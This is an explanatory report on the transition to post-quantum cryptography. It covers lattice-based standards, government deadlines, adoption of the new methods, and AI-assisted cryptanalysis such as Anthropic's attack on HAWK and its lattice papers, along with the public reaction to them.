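NIST had run a public competition for replacements since 2017, according to Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). NIST published three standards in August 2024. Two computers can use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint.

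The problem behind ML-KEM, called learning with errors, starts from school algebra. Suppose a secret consists of two numbers, a and b, and every sum uses the remainder after division by 17. From the equations 3a + 5b = 13 and 6a + 2b = 4, anyone can work out that a is 4 and b is 7. If each right-hand side changes by one, to 14 and 3, the same method gives a = 3 and b = 1, because it multiplies the small errors along with everything else. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors make the answer useless. The key's owner knows the secret, so they can decrypt a message by subtracting it and seeing that only small errors remain.

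The possible error-free right-hand sides form a lattice, and the published values are a point slightly off it. An attacker has to find the nearest lattice point. In two dimensions a person can do this by eye, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known methods take exponential time. Żarski and colleagues report that known quantum methods improve only the constant in the exponent.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which the coefficients in the equations follow a pattern, whereas every coefficient in an unstructured lattice is random. One row of 256 numbers determines the other 255 rows of its block, so the middle version of ML-KEM needs only 2,304 numbers to describe a table of nearly 590,000. The pattern makes the system faster and its keys smaller, but an attacker might find a way to exploit it.

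ML-KEM's designers judged that risk to be small. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes their statement that the best known attacks don't use the structure, so they estimated the system's security as if the structure were absent. The blog's author, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, objects that attackers can look for weaknesses elsewhere. The proof that connects ML-KEM to its lattice problem is also loose, so breaking ML-KEM could be easier than solving the problem.

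In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup to its lattice-based method for agreeing on keys, in case lattices are broken. HQC uses error-correcting codes. The sender adds errors to a message, and only the key's owner can remove them efficiently. NIST had good reason to want a backup based on different mathematics, because researchers using ordinary computers have already broken two earlier candidates from other families, SIKE and Rainbow. But HQC was not yet a finished standard by the end of September 2026. If lattices were broken before it was finished, SLH-DSA could replace them for signatures, but key exchange would have no finished substitute.

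### Official deadlines

President Trump signed an order on post-quantum migration in June 2026. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the dates from the White House budget office's memo of the same month. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but MeriTalk, like Matishak and Martin, says that 2030 applies only to key exchange in the most important systems. The NSA's stages for existing equipment come from OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post quantum cryptography deadline*, and the British dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The European Union set its dates in a 2025 roadmap.

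| Who | What should change | By |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | New purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| NSA | Routers and private networks | 2030 |
| NSA | Browsers, servers and cloud services | 2033 |
| US agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US agencies | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| US agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
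| UK | Large organisations have a plan | 2028 |
| UK | Large organisations finish | 2035 |
| EU | High-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| EU | Medium-risk uses | End of 2035 |

Most private companies face no binding deadline for replacing their encryption. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a roadmap for banks in January, but it sets no regulatory expectations. Some companies are moving faster than governments, and Google plans to finish the replacement in 2029.

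Whether these dates are early enough depends mainly on when a code-breaking machine is built. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues projected one between 2027 and 2033. If it exists at the start of 2033, data that an important US system sent just before the end of 2030 would have stayed secret for only two years. Systems that switch encryption in 2035 would have sent data for about two years that the machine's owner could read at once. If the machine is built in 2040, the last data sent before 2035 would stay secret for five years, which is long enough for a business negotiation but not for medical records.

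### How much has changed

Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, used it for over 35% of its non-automated web traffic in March 2025. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the share passed half in the last week of October. These figures are a year old, cover one company's network, leave out automated traffic and count only key exchange.

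Key exchange was easy to convert because a few companies control most browsers and large servers, and they could add the new method in an ordinary software update. If either side does not support it, the connection falls back on the old one. ML-KEM needs more data, 2,272 bytes per connection compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve exchange, but this hardly affects a modern connection. Browsers generally use a hybrid of the two methods, so an attacker has to break both.

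The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started. Websites prove their identity with signed documents called certificates. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the head of the security company Artemis, who says that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers still use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum. These figures cover one vendor's customers, but they fit the conclusion of Żarski and colleagues that key exchange can move now with little difficulty while authentication remains hard. A website can rely on a new kind of certificate only once visitors' browsers accept it. Post-quantum signatures are also much longer, at least 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and one connection usually carries several.

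Engineers disagree about whether signatures should be hybrids too. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argues that hybrids would waste time because a draft standard already lists 18 combinations of keys that everyone would have to support. He would use ML-DSA alone. That is better if a quantum computer is likely to arrive before the conversion is finished, but worse if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA first.

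Encryption is even harder to replace in hardware. Many devices use a public key, fixed at the factory, to check every software update. If the chip can check only RSA signatures, no update can make it check another kind, so the owner has to replace the device. Keenan Skelly, who runs the company Divergent Labs, gives laptops, routers, firewalls and badge readers as examples. The NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems that they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

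Cryptocurrencies have no central operator who can order a change. The users of a network have to agree on a new kind of signature, and then each owner has to move coins to a new address. Nobody can move coins whose keys are lost. Longer signatures also mean that fewer payments fit in each block. Developers have not settled on one replacement. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake wants other networks to skip lattice-based signatures and use hash-based ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out that systems for computing on encrypted data still need an alternative to lattices.

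### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, according to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model took 60 hours to improve the best known attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. NIST had asked for more signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK was one of nine that reached the third round in May 2026, having passed two rounds of expert review over two years. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from the one behind ML-KEM.

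Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. More exactly, it roughly halved the size of the blocks that a lattice attack must process. Under the model HAWK's designers use to estimate the difficulty of attacks, the number of operations needed to attack the smaller version fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but that is still too many to carry out in practice. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July. No one had deployed it, and Anthropic said the attack did not affect NIST's other standards. The company also reported an attack on AES, but only on a deliberately weakened version of the kind researchers use for study.

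Comparing sixty hours with two years isn't quite fair, because the two years are the length of the review, and we don't know how many hours reviewers spent looking for this kind of attack. We also don't know how many other schemes the model attacked without success. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) describes an article in which the University of Michigan cryptographer Chris Peikert asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. A scheme that has withstood months of effort by a strong model deserves more trust than one that no model has tried to break, but outsiders can't tell the two apart unless companies publish both kinds of result.

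AI has also helped to make attacks on the old systems more efficient. Besides the partly AI-assisted improvements to elliptic-curve circuits, a paper of 23 November described how AI-assisted optimisation could reduce the computing resources needed for a quantum attack on RSA-2048, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

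On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for several structured-lattice problems, including some variants of the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The company found no new attack that an ordinary computer could run.

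The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published an assessment the same day. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. The table shows the difference with two invented formulas, 2^(n/2) steps for an exponential method and 2^((log₂ n)⁴) for a quasi-polynomial one.

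| Size n | Exponential method | Quasi-polynomial method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ steps | 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps |

In this illustration, the quasi-polynomial method is much slower at realistic sizes and becomes faster only when n approaches 200,000. Anthropic's algorithm has the same weakness. The review group found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Google's attack on elliptic-curve keys, by comparison, needs about 2²⁶ of its main operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* adds that the new attack would need billions of reliable qubits.

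The design of the standards gives further protection. The attack improves relative to older methods as the lattice's blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the block size at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. Enlarging the blocks to strengthen a lattice system would give much less protection than cryptographers had expected.

The papers still weaken the long-term case for structured lattices, because they show a way, in theory, to exploit the structure, which designers could say for years that nobody had found. Anthropic called it "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in future, and the review group expects improvements to the attack soon. IT-Administrator also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture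 about the minimum time any method needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of the review group, thinks researchers may improve Anthropic's attack but says it remains very far from practical, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

Outsiders can check part of this. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published a version of its main claims that can be checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A verified proof shows that the mathematics is right, but not what the result means for a real system. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they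 need do not exist.

The review group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer can break the old systems. It advised organisations to use the highest security level their applications can support and to combine systems based on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, including less efficient ones.

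### The rumours and the statements of 2 December

The published papers were much less alarming than the rumours before them. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical result that would not endanger systems in use. He added that he had heard of further-reaching breaks that would be dangerous if real, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website without explanation, and some readers took this as a sign that the company had broken something important. Anthropic's papers match the theoretical result Aaronson described, but nobody has published anything like the more dangerous breaks he had heard of.

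On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported new findings that weaken some of the cryptography people now rely on. They said the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but did not identify them or the systems affected. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

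Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. ML-KEM is already in use, so the papers could fit the description. But the NSA referred to several companies, and its guidance still recommends the lattice standards, which would be odd if it doubted their security. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the investor Nic Carter's suggestion that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to break RSA or elliptic-curve keys, or that the NSA was simply reacting to the lattice result. Both explanations are guesses. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

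The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot yet upgrade. The longer key helps against ordinary computers but does little against a quantum computer. Żarski and colleagues list an attack on RSA-3072 that needs 2,043 logical qubits, compared with 1,399 for RSA-2048. The NSA's advice is weak evidence of a new attack, because the agency had required at least 3,072 bits for RSA in its own systems years earlier.

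### Less time, or a working response?

These events could mean that AI is shortening the time defenders have. AI can bring the code-breaking machine closer, and each year taken off z in Mosca's inequality adds a year of exposure. If the machine in the earlier example arrives in 9 years instead of 12, exposure rises from 6 years to 9, and the owner would have to finish the replacement in 5 years instead of 8 to get back to 6. AI might write the new software faster, but it can't replace millions of chips or persuade the owners of old bitcoin to move their coins. An attack that worked on ordinary computers would be worse, because z would be zero.

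AI could also find a flaw in the replacement, forcing defenders to start again. Suppose this happens in year 8, just after the owner finishes the first replacement. If a second replacement takes another 8 years, exposure in the original example grows from 6 years to 14. If the owner built the system so that engineers can swap algorithms in 2 years, exposure grows only to 8 years. Security engineers call this ability crypto-agility, and the NSA and the review group both recommend it.

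The other reading is that the response is working. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes cryptography as "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence", and there is some evidence for this. NIST started its competition for replacement algorithms before anyone had a quantum computer able to break existing encryption. HAWK's flaw came to light while it was still a candidate, and its designers dropped it at once. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, so specialists could explain the result on the day it appeared.

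The evidence for this reading is strongest for key exchange on the web, where more than half of the human traffic Cloudflare measured had switched to post-quantum methods before any quantum computer could break the old ones. The first reading fits better for signatures, fixed hardware and cryptocurrencies. Attacks on the old systems require fewer and fewer resources, their replacement has hardly begun, and the agencies did not set earlier deadlines when they issued their warnings on 2 December. New encryption also cannot protect data that an adversary has already copied.

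The disclosures were orderly partly because Anthropic made the discoveries, wanted them published and chose the timing. Even so, the applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why the company had let an "uncontrolled fear cycle" build up beforehand. An intelligence agency that found a practical attack with a similar model would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Review panels and replaceable algorithms can limit the damage once defenders know about a flaw, but the main protection against an undisclosed attack is to have used a hybrid already.
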